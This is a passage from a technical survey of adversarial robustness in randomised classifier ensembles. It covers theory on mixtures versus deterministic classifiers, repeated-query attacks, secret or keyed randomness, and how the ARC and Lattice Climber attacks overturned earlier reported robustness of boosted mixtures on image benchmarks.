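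The class of all measurable regions meets the condition, which agrees with Pydi and Jog's result that single classifiers suffice for that class. Any class of nested regions also meets it, because the union of two nested regions is the larger one and the intersection is the smaller one.

Networks of fixed size generally do not meet this condition. For example, a network with one input and one hidden layer of W ReLU units has a piecewise linear score with at most W bends, so the score can change sign at most W + 1 times. If W is even, two such networks can each have a +1 region with W boundary points. If those regions are far apart, their union has 2W boundary points, which is more than one network of this size can produce. Even when the condition fails, mixing may not help, because another network in the class may be as robust as the missing union.

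### Three or more labels

With three or more labels, a mixture can beat every deterministic classifier, however large. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) gives an example in which the data consists of three points, each with a different label, in proportions ω₁ ≥ ω₂ ≥ ω₃. The attacker can move each point a distance of up to ε.

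| Position of the points | Lowest risk, random classifier | Lowest risk, deterministic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All more than 2ε apart | 0 | 0 |
| Points 1 and 2 within 2ε, point 3 far from both | ω₂ | ω₂ |
| All three balls share a point | 1 − ω₁ | 1 − ω₁ |
| Balls overlap only in pairs, ω₁ at least 1/2 | 1 − ω₁ | 1 − ω₁ |
| Balls overlap only in pairs, ω₁ below 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 − ω₁ |

Only the last row has a gap. An equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε has the required shape because its corners are less than 2ε apart, but its centre is about 1.1ε from each of them, out of the attacker's reach.

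A deterministic classifier gives every location a single label. Any two of the three balls overlap, so it cannot be correct throughout both, and it is therefore robust at no more than one of the three points. Its risk is at least 1 − ω₁, which is 2/3 when the shares are equal.

A random classifier can assign each overlap to either of its two labels with equal probability. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues build it as an equal mixture of six deterministic classifiers, one for each priority order of the labels, but two with opposite orders are enough. One assigns every overlap to the lower-numbered label, and the other to the higher-numbered label. Only the first is robust at point 1, and only the second at point 3. At point 2, the attacker can fool the first by moving towards point 1 and the second by moving towards point 3, but no move fools both. The mixture's error is therefore 1/2 at every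 point.

No classifier can do better. If the shares are equal, the attacker sends half of each point's probability to each of the two neighbouring overlaps. Every overlap then holds two labels in equal amounts, and any answer is wrong half the time.

The threshold argument fails with three labels because one number no longer describes the mixture's output. With two labels, raising the threshold shrinks one label's region and enlarges the other's, but with three, a separate threshold for each label can leave some inputs with no label and others with several. Choosing the most probable label does not help either, because two labels tie in every overlap, and any rule for breaking the ties produces a deterministic classifier with a risk of at least 1 − ω₁.

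The exception arises only when inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other. Otherwise, the nearest-class rule has zero risk for any number of labels.

### Voting over fixed random seeds

The members of a mixture cannot all vote when there are infinitely many, as in a noise-injection defence. For two labels, the threshold classifier for input noise is a form of randomised smoothing, but computing q(x) exactly would take infinitely many passes. A practical alternative is to draw a fixed, finite set of random seeds once and use the resulting networks to vote on every input.

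Fixing a single random seed would not be enough, because it reduces the mixture to one of its members. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this fact to analyse defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise step by step. It splits measured robustness into a part that remains when attacker and defender use the same fixed randomness, and a residual. For a mixture, the first part is the members' average robust accuracy. The residual contains the matching-penny gap and any robustness that appears only because the attack is poorly suited to randomised defences.

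Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove how many seeds a majority vote needs. Let A be the set of altered versions of an input that the attacker can choose from, which must be finite, and let |A| be their number. Choose a margin η below 1/2 and a failure probability δ, and draw

$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

seeds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's adversarial risk is then at most δ plus the share of inputs on which the attacker can make the randomised classifier err with probability 1/2 − η or more.

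If the randomised classifier errs on an altered input with probability below 1/2 − η, the chance that at least half of the t seeds give a wrong answer is at most exp(−2η²t). This follows from the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sample average falls far from its expected value. The chance that this happens for at least one of the |A| altered versions is at most |A| exp(−2η²t), so the number of seeds needs to grow only with the logarithm of |A|.

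For pictures, even the logarithm of |A| is large. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, so |A| can reach 17 to the power of 3,072, and its logarithm is about 8,700. For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 87 million seeds. The constant of 100 is larger than the proof needs, and its inequalities require only about 436,000 seeds, but that is still far too many passes per query. The number of seeds required grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

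The vote "nearly preserves" robustness only in a limited sense. Two randomised classifiers can have the same adversarial risk of 0.3 but produce votes with very different risks. If the attacker's chance of success is 30% on every input, the vote's risk falls to nearly zero. If the chance is 50% on 60% of the inputs and zero elsewhere, the vote may fail on all of that 60%, which would double the risk. In general, Ahmadi and colleagues bound the share of dangerous inputs by 2R/(1 − 2η), where R is the randomised classifier's risk. The most robust CIFAR-10 mixture that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured had a risk of about 0.48, and at that level the bound guarantees almost nothing.

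With two labels, the defender can avoid the doubling by combining this sampling argument with the threshold theorem. With the same number of seeds, the classifier that picks one of the t fixed seeds at random has a risk of at most R + η + δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. This classifier is a randomised ensemble with t members, so by the theorem some threshold vote over the same seeds has no higher risk, though its threshold may differ from 1/2.

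Ahmadi and colleagues also tested fixed seeds on CIFAR-10, using a defence by Dong and Xu in which three quarters of the filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18 are random. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed set of random filters, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a vote over 30 passes with fresh random filters.

| Test, budget 8/255 | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 fresh draws |
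|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Fixing the seeds did not reduce accuracy in this test, but both columns report results for votes, so the experiment does not compare a vote with a single random draw. Training a separate network for each seed also goes beyond the theorem, which keeps the original classifier. The accuracies are probably too high. Both defences were more accurate under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that is normally stronger than PGD, than under PGD itself, which suggests that the attacks were poorly suited to them.

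### What the mixture saves

The table compares ways of using M networks of width W and depth D. It gives computation and storage as multiples of what one of these networks needs. The last row is a single dense network that takes up as much storage as all M networks together.

| Classifier | Width | Depth | Computation per query | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised ensemble | W | D | 1 | M |
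| Average of the members' scores | MW | D | M | M |
| Weighted vote, members side by side | MW | D + 1 | about M | about M |
| Weighted vote, members in sequence | about W + d + 1 | about MD | about M | about M |
| Dense network | about √M·W | D | about M | about M |

A mixture therefore needs a smaller network and less computation per query than the deterministic network that replaces it, but no less storage. The same is true of noise-injection defences, because a vote over t fixed seeds can reuse their single set of weights. So for two labels, an operator who can run every member on every query should look for the best vote instead of drawing one member at random.

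A replacement network needs a width of at most MW, but this bound has no fixed size for the best possible mixture, which may have any number of members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give no lower bound on the width a single network needs to match a mixture, and they leave the trade-off between risk and complexity to future work. The upper bound is exact in the four-point example, where ReLU networks of width 1 cannot match the mixture at any depth and a network of width 2 beats it. At practical sizes, a single network only slightly wider than the members might do just as well, with a boundary quite unlike that of any vote among them.

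## What the attacker knows and how often it can try

Adversarial risk is the attacker's average chance of success on a single query. But an attacker trying to fool a face-recognition login needs to succeed only once and may be able to try again after each failure. If the classifier randomly draws a new network from the mixture for each query, the same picture may fail at first and work later.

### Repeating the same picture

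Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Their attacker submits one picture again and again and sees only the label. If the picture fools the classifier with probability p per query and the draws are independent, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

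$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is about 97% when p = 1/2 and N = 5, and about 40% when p = 5% and N = 10.

Lucas and colleagues compare a randomised classifier with a copy that makes one random draw and reuses it for every query. Both have the same chance p of misclassifying a given picture on the first query, and both make Np errors on average over N queries. The copy makes either N errors or none, so its chance of at least one error stays at p, while the randomised classifier's chance rises with N. Lucas and colleagues conclude that a persistent attacker always does better against the randomised classifier.

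This holds only if both versions receive the same picture. An attacker who knows which draw the copy uses can choose a different picture for it. In the matching-pennies game with two networks, such an attacker fools the fixed network every time, while the mixture resists all five of five attempts with probability 1/32.

To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to n copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, divided the results into groups of n and counted each group's most common label as one answer. The deterministic version used the same n noise patterns for every query. Even without optimising a perturbation, an attacker who could try repeatedly made the randomised version less accurate than the deterministic one at every n tested,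 including the 100 copies used in the original defence.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues found larger losses in three defences that use a diffusion model to clean pictures before classifying them. They tested 512 CIFAR-10 pictures ten times each, with fresh noise for each test and an attack budget of 8/255. The table gives the average accuracy and the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly all ten times, both in per cent.

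| Defence | Unaltered, average | Unaltered, all ten | Attacked, average | Attacked, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.0 | 76.6 | 42.5 | 22.7 |
| GDMP | 93.3 | 83.8 | 41.6 | 27.5 |
| LM | 87.8 | 74.6 | 16.2 | 8.0 |

DiffPure mislabels 9% of unaltered pictures on average, but 23% of them at least once in ten attempts.

The formula applies to each picture separately, so an operator cannot put the average error rate into it. If every attacked picture had the same 57.5% chance of fooling DiffPure, about 0.02% would survive ten attempts. In the experiment, 22.7% survived, because some pictures are much harder to attack than others.

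Testing each picture once doesn't reveal these differences. If the classifier labels a picture correctly half the time, the chance that it does so on ten attempts in a row is only about one in a thousand. Wang and colleagues prove that the standard estimate tends to overstate robustness to M attempts when it uses fewer than M tests per picture.

### Taking the randomness out

Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomness was what made these defences robust in the first place. They fixed the random seed in three published defences and ran PGD on both versions of each, using CIFAR-10:

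- **Randomised smoothing:** the two versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five noisy copies.
- **An energy-based defence**, which adds noise and then refines the picture with a network that scores how natural it looks: the two versions behaved almost identically, whether the defence used one, two or five noisy copies.
- **DiffPure:** robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with the same noise every time and 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns. With three patterns it matched the original.

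They concluded that most of the robustness came from the voting, refining and denoising. They advised designers to avoid randomness where possible and, if they do use it, to test a deterministic version as well.

The smoothing result is weak evidence about mixtures that draw one member, because a vote over many noisy copies hardly depends on which noise it uses. The DiffPure result is also weak evidence, because 88% is close to the defence's accuracy on unaltered pictures, which means the attack barely worked. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients through the diffusion model. Under its attack, only 17.2% of pictures survived ten draws from DiffPure. With a majority vote over ten draws, which takes ten times as much computation as a single draw, 39.5% survived.

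Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the source of robustness in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They built two DiffPure-style defences, one that adds noise only at the start and one that also adds noise during the denoising steps. Both lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew all the noise, but the second kept much of it when the attacker knew only the initial noise. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, so their "deterministic" version may have left the later noise random, which could explain part of the 67%.

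Weak attacks could also explain why a randomised mixture appears robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators to fix the randomness and check that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

Deterministic classifiers are easier to test. Lucas and colleagues searched a grid of points in slices of one to six dimensions around each picture, and ran PGD in the same slices. On an undefended network, the grid search succeeded on 98% of the pictures that any of their searches could attack, and one run of PGD succeeded on 92%. On k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence, the grid search succeeded on 95% and PGD on only 63%, so the defence was making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find rather than removing them. With a randomised classifier, the evaluator would have to query every grid point many times.

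Fixing the seed can also invalidate randomised smoothing's certificate, a proven distance within which no change to the picture alters the answer. The proof relies on fresh random samples and fails if the attacker can optimise against a known set of noise patterns. Lucas and colleagues lost the certificate in their deterministic version, although their attacks did not exploit its absence.

### Unlimited attempts against a finite mixture

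The matching-penny quantities show how a mixture's risk grows with the number of attempts. At an input x with label y, the best single change fools members with a total probability of μ_max(x, y). If every attempt meets a fresh, independent draw, the attacker can do no better than repeat that change, so the risk after N attempts is

$$R_N(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[1-\big(1-\mu_{\max}(x,y)\big)^N\Big].$$

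In a finite mixture, every member has some positive probability p_i. If the attacker can fool even one member at x, μ_max is at least that member's p_i, and the chance of success approaches 1 as N grows. With unlimited attempts, the risk is therefore the share of inputs at which at least one member is vulnerable. This share cannot be smaller than any single member's risk, so

$$R_\infty(\mu)\;\ge\;\max_i R(f_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i p_i R(f_i)\;\ge\;\inf_h R(h).$$

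Against such an attacker, a finite mixture is thus no better than its worst member or the best single network in the class. A deterministic network's risk does not change with the number of attempts. Against a mixture of five equally likely members that each need a different change, 14 attempts are enough for a 95% chance of success.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used BARRE to train a mixture of five ResNet-20 networks with a robust accuracy of 47.4%. An attacker with unlimited attempts would lower that to at most 39.8%, the average robust accuracy of the five networks. The best of the five has about 42% on its own.

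A continuous mixture can avoid this if each change has zero probability of fooling a randomly drawn member. In the earlier example with a data point at the origin and a boundary in a random direction, the chance of success stays at zero after any finite number of attempts. With the larger budget of 1.1ε, where one move fools 14% of the members, at least one of five attempts succeeds slightly more than half the time. If the share were one in a million, the attacker would need about 690,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

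Wang and colleagues set a similar goal for random purification, which is that no single perturbation should work against many draws. DiffPure is far from meeting this goal, since their perturbations fooled it on 57.5% of draws on average.

### Secret draws, keyed draws and query limits

One remedy is to choose a network at random once, at deployment, and keep the choice secret. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) considers using a different random seed for each installation, so two copies of the same product can give different answers to the same input.

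If a mixture has M members and all are public, the attacker can soon find out which one was drawn. It submits a picture on which two members disagree, and the answer rules out at least one of them. If every pair of members disagrees on some picture, at most M − 1 queries identify the drawn member. The attacker then faces one known network, so the expected risk is the average of the members' risks.

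That is still better than fresh draws against a persistent attacker. In the four-point example, the best single linear classifier has a risk of 1/3. The table gives the risk of the equal mixture of f₁ and f₂ when the attacker doesn't know the draw at first and can change the perturbation between attempts.

| Attempts per point | Fresh draw each time | One secret draw, kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
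| 2 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 31/64 | 1/3 |
| Unlimited | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If the attacker gets a second attempt, a mixture that draws a new network for each attempt does worse than the best single classifier. A mixture that keeps the same network loses its advantage but does no worse than that classifier.

A randomly drawn classifier stays secret longer if the attacker cannot list the possible classifiers. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, use hidden random bits as a key. They assign +1 or −1 to each class at random, train a network to separate the two groups, and repeat this with new assignments. The signs assigned to each class form a random codeword. The classifier runs all the networks and returns the class whose codeword best matches their outputs, or abstains if none is close.

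The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm but not the codewords. Shi and colleagues prove security against queries chosen in advance, provided that no perturbation fools nearly all possible two-group networks. They assume this condition holds and support it with experiments. The proof does not cover attackers who choose each query after seeing earlier answers.

Other defences use a key to transform the input. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and training data but not the key, which the defender uses in both training and testing. In *Toward Universal Detection of AEs via Pseudorandom Classifiers*, Zhu et al. apply a keyed pseudorandom function to the input to make their detector harder to bypass. These defences keep more secret than the default threat model allows, because in that model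 the attacker knows every member. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) concedes that keeping a key secret is not trivial.

An operator can also use the picture and a secret key to choose the member, so that the same picture always goes to the same member. The members can then be public, and the outputs of a good pseudorandom function do not reveal its key. *ADS-C* (2026) uses a similar method to stop outsiders from training a copy of a model on its answers. It uses a fixed seed to select which inputs to answer wrongly, because an attacker could average out fresh randomness by repeating the query. The drawback is that the same inputs always get wrong answers.

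Computing the draw from the picture only stops an attacker from getting a new draw by resubmitting the identical picture. The attacker can change one pixel by one step to get a different picture and, in effect, a new draw. If the operator computes the draw from a coarser version of the picture, small changes may leave the draw the same, but the attacker can still try a different perturbation for each member.

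Like all these schemes, fresh draws depend on keeping something secret. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who learns the seed or starting state of the random number generator can know the noise in advance.

For query limits to work, only the next random draw has to stay secret, but the operator has to recognise repeated attempts. Kassis and colleagues contrast logins, where a service can block someone after about ten failures, with filters for spam, phishing and child abuse images that keep no record of earlier attempts. Attackers can also split their attempts among several people or accounts. To keep the chance of success in ten attempts below 5%, the chance per attempt has to be about 0.5% or less, whereas the trained mixtures measured so far have average risks near 50%.

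### When the average is the right measure

In reply to Lucas and colleagues, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say they are interested in expected accuracy, which in practice means the probability of error or the long-run average. They do not dispute the repeated-attempt formula, but their theorems are about expected accuracy. Which of the two matters depends on how much harm a single error does.

The long-run average is a suitable measure for a spam filter whose users care how many unwanted messages arrive. If a sender submits a million messages, a filter that stops half of them spares users half a million. The average also suits Roussillon and Loiseau's fraud game, where the attacker's gains add up over many attempts. The average is unsuitable for a company that could lose its passwords to one phishing message.

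The success rate of a single attempt matters most where failure has consequences. If an automatic passport gate rejects a traveller, they have to face an officer and may not get a second try. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p, gains v from success and loses c from failure. An attempt is then worthwhile only when pv exceeds (1 − p)c, so lowering p from 1 to 1/2 deters any attacker who would lose more from failure than they would gain from success.

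In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) define security against an attacker who may submit only one altered version of each starting picture, because resubmitting near-copies would inflate the success rate. Even under this rule, attackers with full knowledge defeated all three randomised defences tested, although the attacks needed more steps or larger changes when there was more randomness. Sharad and colleagues suggest that randomised classifiers may still be safe where the attacker can make only small changes or has to produce them in real time.

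## The first trained mixtures and the attack that overturned their results

Researchers tested the first trained mixtures against an attacker who gets one attempt at each picture. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues reported that a mixture of two networks was far more robust than a single adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) and *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) independently showed that the gain came from testing with a weak attack. Under stronger attacks, mixtures trained the same way did worse than the single network.

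### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues named their method after boosting, a family of techniques that train each new classifier to correct the failures of the earlier ones. It has four steps:

1. Train a network h₁ with adversarial training.
2. Run PGD on h₁ to produce an altered copy of the training set.
3. Train a network h₂ on the altered pictures in the ordinary way, without attacking h₂ itself.
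4. Answer each query with h₂ with probability α and with h₁ otherwise. Choose α by trying a range of values.

The published results use α = 0.2. When Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the search on their own networks, it settled near 0.1.

The recipe is modelled on Pinot and colleagues' theorem about mixing a classifier with the defender's best response to an attack on it, and uses h₂ as the best response. They wrote that the theorem ensures the mixture performs at least as well as h₁. But the theorem assumes an exact best response, which training only approximates, and a penalty on the attacker for moving inputs, which PGD doesn't include.

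### The scores of 2020

Pinot and colleagues tested 28-layer image networks with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes a misclassification. If that change exceeded the budget, Pinot's team used the original picture instead. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with ℓ2 budgets on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Data set and classifier | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | C&W, ℓ2 0.4 | C&W, ℓ2 0.6 | C&W, ℓ2 0.8 |
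|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 83 | 42 | 60 | 47 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 80 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| CIFAR-100, single network | 58 | 26 | 38 | 29 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100, mixture | 56 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 38 |

Mixing seemed to account for only 9 or 10 of the 13 points gained on CIFAR-10. The mixture scored 55% and the single network in the table scored 42%, but the mixture's first member scored 46% by itself. With the 42% network as its first member, the mixture scored 52%.

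Doubling the ℓ2 budget from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the single network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 25 points but the mixture's by only 7. In hindsight this looks suspicious, because one would expect the same result if the attack could not use the larger budget against the mixture.

Pinot and colleagues knew that earlier randomised defences had failed under better attacks, and warned that their own came with no certified guarantee. To test it, they computed the average over the two members exactly instead of sampling, and ran PGD for 100 steps from three random starts. Using 200 steps made no difference. They also checked that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. These checks test how well the attack maximises its objective, so they missed the flaw in the objective itself.

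Their PGD attack averaged the members' scores and then computed the loss, while the averaged-loss attack computes each member's loss and then averages the losses. Dbouk and Shanbhag later tried both versions and found little or no difference between them.

### An attack on a classifier that nobody uses

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, had already warned that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be "arbitrarily ineffective". Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out why for linear members and two labels. Suppose member i has the score w_i·x + b_i and the defender draws it with probability p_i. The gradient of the expected cross-entropy is then

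$$g=-y\sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i\,w_i,$$

where y is the right label, +1 or −1, and λ_i is the probability that member i assigns to the wrong label.

PGD would follow the same direction against a single linear classifier with weights Σ p_i λ_i w_i, which Dbouk and Shanbhag call the auxiliary classifier. It changes from step to step and need not match any member of the mixture, so the averaged-loss attack may use its perturbation budget to fool a classifier that the mixture never uses to make predictions.

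For example, suppose a mixture has two equally likely members that classify points in the plane. The first gives the right label wherever x₁ is below 1, and the second wherever x₂ is below 1. The input is at the origin, and the attacker can move it a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2. The attacker can't fool both members at once, because the nearest point that does so is (1, 1), about 1.41 away. But moving the input to (1.2, 0) fools the first member, so the attacker can succeed half the time.

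The averaged-loss attack does not find this move. At the origin both members contribute equally to the gradient, so the attack goes up the diagonal and stops at the edge of the budget, at about (0.85, 0.85), where both members still classify the input correctly. The measured robust accuracy is therefore 100%, although the true figure is 50%.

More computation does not help the attack if each member's score equals the distance to its boundary. The average cross-entropy is 0.62 at (0.85, 0.85) and 0.56 at (1.2, 0), so the attack settles on (0.85, 0.85), the allowed point with the highest loss, even though that point causes no errors. If the scores were ten times as steep, an attack that started slightly off the diagonal would end near (1.2, 0) or (0, 1.2) and fool one member.

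Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect in trained networks. A mixture of two ResNet-20 networks had a robust accuracy of 61.1% under the plain averaged-loss attack, 62.8% with a random start and 63.0% with ten random restarts. With restarts, the attack keeps the input change that gives the highest expected loss, and for this mixture a higher loss meant slightly fewer errors.

### Going through the members in turn

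Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative is ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. For linear members it works as follows:

1. Take the members in order of probability, starting with the likeliest.
2. Find the shortest route from the input to the current member's boundary, and add a step in that direction to the change built up so far. If the boundary is within the budget, make the step long enough to fool this member even after scaling the total change to the budget.
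3. Compute the mixture's expected accuracy with the new change. Keep the change if accuracy has not risen, and otherwise return to the previous one.

In the example, ARC goes to (1.2, 0) for the first member and finds the 50% error at once.

Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if, whenever all members label an input correctly and some allowed change would fool at least one of them, the attack finds such a change. They prove that ARC is consistent for linear members. ARC takes the members in turn, and its current change fools none of them until it gets to one that an allowed change can fool. The step for that member lowers the expected accuracy, and ARC never accepts a later change that raises it again.

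The averaged-loss attack is not consistent. In the counterexample, two members have opposite weights and equal biases, so their gradients cancel at the input and the attack never moves. A random start would usually avoid this, but not in the example with the diagonal.

For neural networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation at the current point and repeats the pass, 20 times for small images. The consistency proof does not cover this version. The direction depends on which wrong label has the nearest boundary, and checking every label is slow when there are many. On CIFAR-100, checking only the four highest-scoring wrong labels cut the running time from 50 minutes to under 4, and the measured robust accuracy rose only from 17.32% to 17.45%.

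### The mixtures under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained mixtures with Boosted Adversarial Training and tested each one against both attacks, using the weights that scored best under the averaged-loss attack. Their data sets included SVHN (images of house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget was 128/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. "Single" is the accuracy of the adversarially trained first member under PGD, and "averaged" is the accuracy of the mixture under the averaged-loss attack.

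| Data set and network | ℓ∞ single | ℓ∞ averaged | ℓ∞ ARC | ℓ2 single | ℓ2 averaged | ℓ2 ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 65.9 |
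| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 | 34.6 | 41.9 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

In all 16 settings, the mixture beats the single network under the averaged-loss attack but loses to it under ARC. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the mixture weights and measured robustness with ARC, using h₁ alone was always best.

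The table slightly exaggerates how far the mixture falls behind, because ARC is also a stronger attack than PGD on a single network. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 with the ℓ∞ budget, ARC lowers the single network's score from 45.7% to 42.4%, so the mixture is less than 2 points behind instead of 5. Dbouk and Shanbhag give ARC scores for the single network in eight of the settings. The mixture is behind in seven of these and ahead only on SVHN with the ℓ∞ budget, by 52.0% to 49.0%.

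Zhang and colleagues broke the defence with a smaller change to the original attack. That attack averaged the members' raw scores, which does not match how a mixture makes errors, because a mixture averages its members' answers. Zhang and colleagues converted each member's scores into probabilities before averaging them. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of nine-layer networks had 60.7% accuracy under the original attack and 37.4% under theirs, while a single adversarially trained network had 45.1%.

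A simpler attack would also have raised doubts about the results. Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations made for h₁ alone lowered the mixture's score to 54.6%, below its score under the attack on both networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag likewise found that attacking only h₁ worked better than the averaged attacks when h₁ had at least 80% of the weight.

### A second member that always fails

Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked h₂ alone. Its robust accuracy was at most 0.13% in eight settings. Training on pictures altered to fool h₁ had made h₂ resistant to those alterations, but not to alterations aimed at h₂ itself.

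Such a member can contribute little, according to the risk formula for two-member mixtures. Suppose that h₁ has a robust accuracy of 46% and 80% of the weight, as in the best CIFAR-10 mixture of 2020, and that the attacker can always fool h₂. Even if no single change fooled both members, the mixture's robust accuracy would be only 47.6%. The 2020 mixture therefore could not have reached its reported 55% if its second network was as weak as those that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained.

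The odd result on SVHN has a related explanation. A mixture whose second member always fails can score above 50% only if h₁ does so alone. On SVHN with the ℓ∞ budget, h₁ scores at most 49.0%, so ARC must have missed some successful attacks when it measured 52.0% for the mixture.

### Changes that ARC misses

Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, explain that ARC targets one member at a time, so it may miss a change that fools several together. The example with boundaries at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 shows this when the budget grows. The table gives the mixture's error in per cent under the best possible attack, the averaged-loss attack and the linear version of ARC.

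| Euclidean budget | Best attack | Averaged-loss attack | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a budget of 1.5, moving along the diagonal reaches (1.06, 1.06), which fools both members. ARC first moves to (1.5, 0), which fools one member, and then to about (0.66, 1.35), which fools the other but no longer the first. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues varied the angle between two linear boundaries and found that each attack beat the other at some angles.

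Their own attack builds a pool of members that can all be fooled by a single change to the input. It tries to add the other members one at a time, searching for a change that fools both the new member and the whole pool. If it finds none, it leaves that member out. The attack minimises a loss that Perdomo and Singer had also used. This loss is zero for any member already fooled, so those members no longer affect the direction of the change. For linear members and two labels, with suitable settings, the attack ends with a pool to which no member can be added without making it impossible for a single change to fool them all.

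That pool may still not be the largest possible. Suppose a mixture has four equally likely members. One change fools members 1, 2 and 3, another fools members 1 and 4, and no change fools member 4 together with two others. An attack that adds member 1 and then member 4 stops at an error of 50%, although the first change would have produced an error of 75%.

No efficient method can always find the best attack on a mixture, unless a widely believed conjecture is wrong. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for linear members with equal weights, and Perdomo and Singer proved a similar result in 2019. The difficulty comes from the number of members, because when that number is fixed and the members are linear, Perdomo and Singer's method finds the best attack in polynomial time by searching each combination of answers separately. A better attack than ARC would only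 lower the scores of the 2020 mixtures further.

### Ensembles trained for diverse gradients

Other groups had trained ensembles so that a perturbation made for one member would not fool the rest. They meant the members to answer jointly, but an operator can also pick one at random. Some of these methods push the members' gradients in different directions, which makes the averaged-loss attack less reliable because the gradients partly cancel when averaged.

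Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives each member different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the perturbations made against another member, but none of those made against itself. A mixture that chose among the three with equal odds had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 43.4% under the averaged-loss attack, close to that of a single adversarially trained network, but only 14.9% under ARC.

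The mixture would have scored 67% if no change had fooled more than one of its three networks. It scored 14.9%, so ARC's changes fooled more than 2.5 of the three on average, despite the low transfer between them. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same weakness in ensembles trained with Pang and colleagues' diversity method and in those trained with TRS, which combines diverse gradients with smoother networks. ARC was stronger than the averaged-loss attack on both, by a wide margin for TRS.

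### What the theorems still allow

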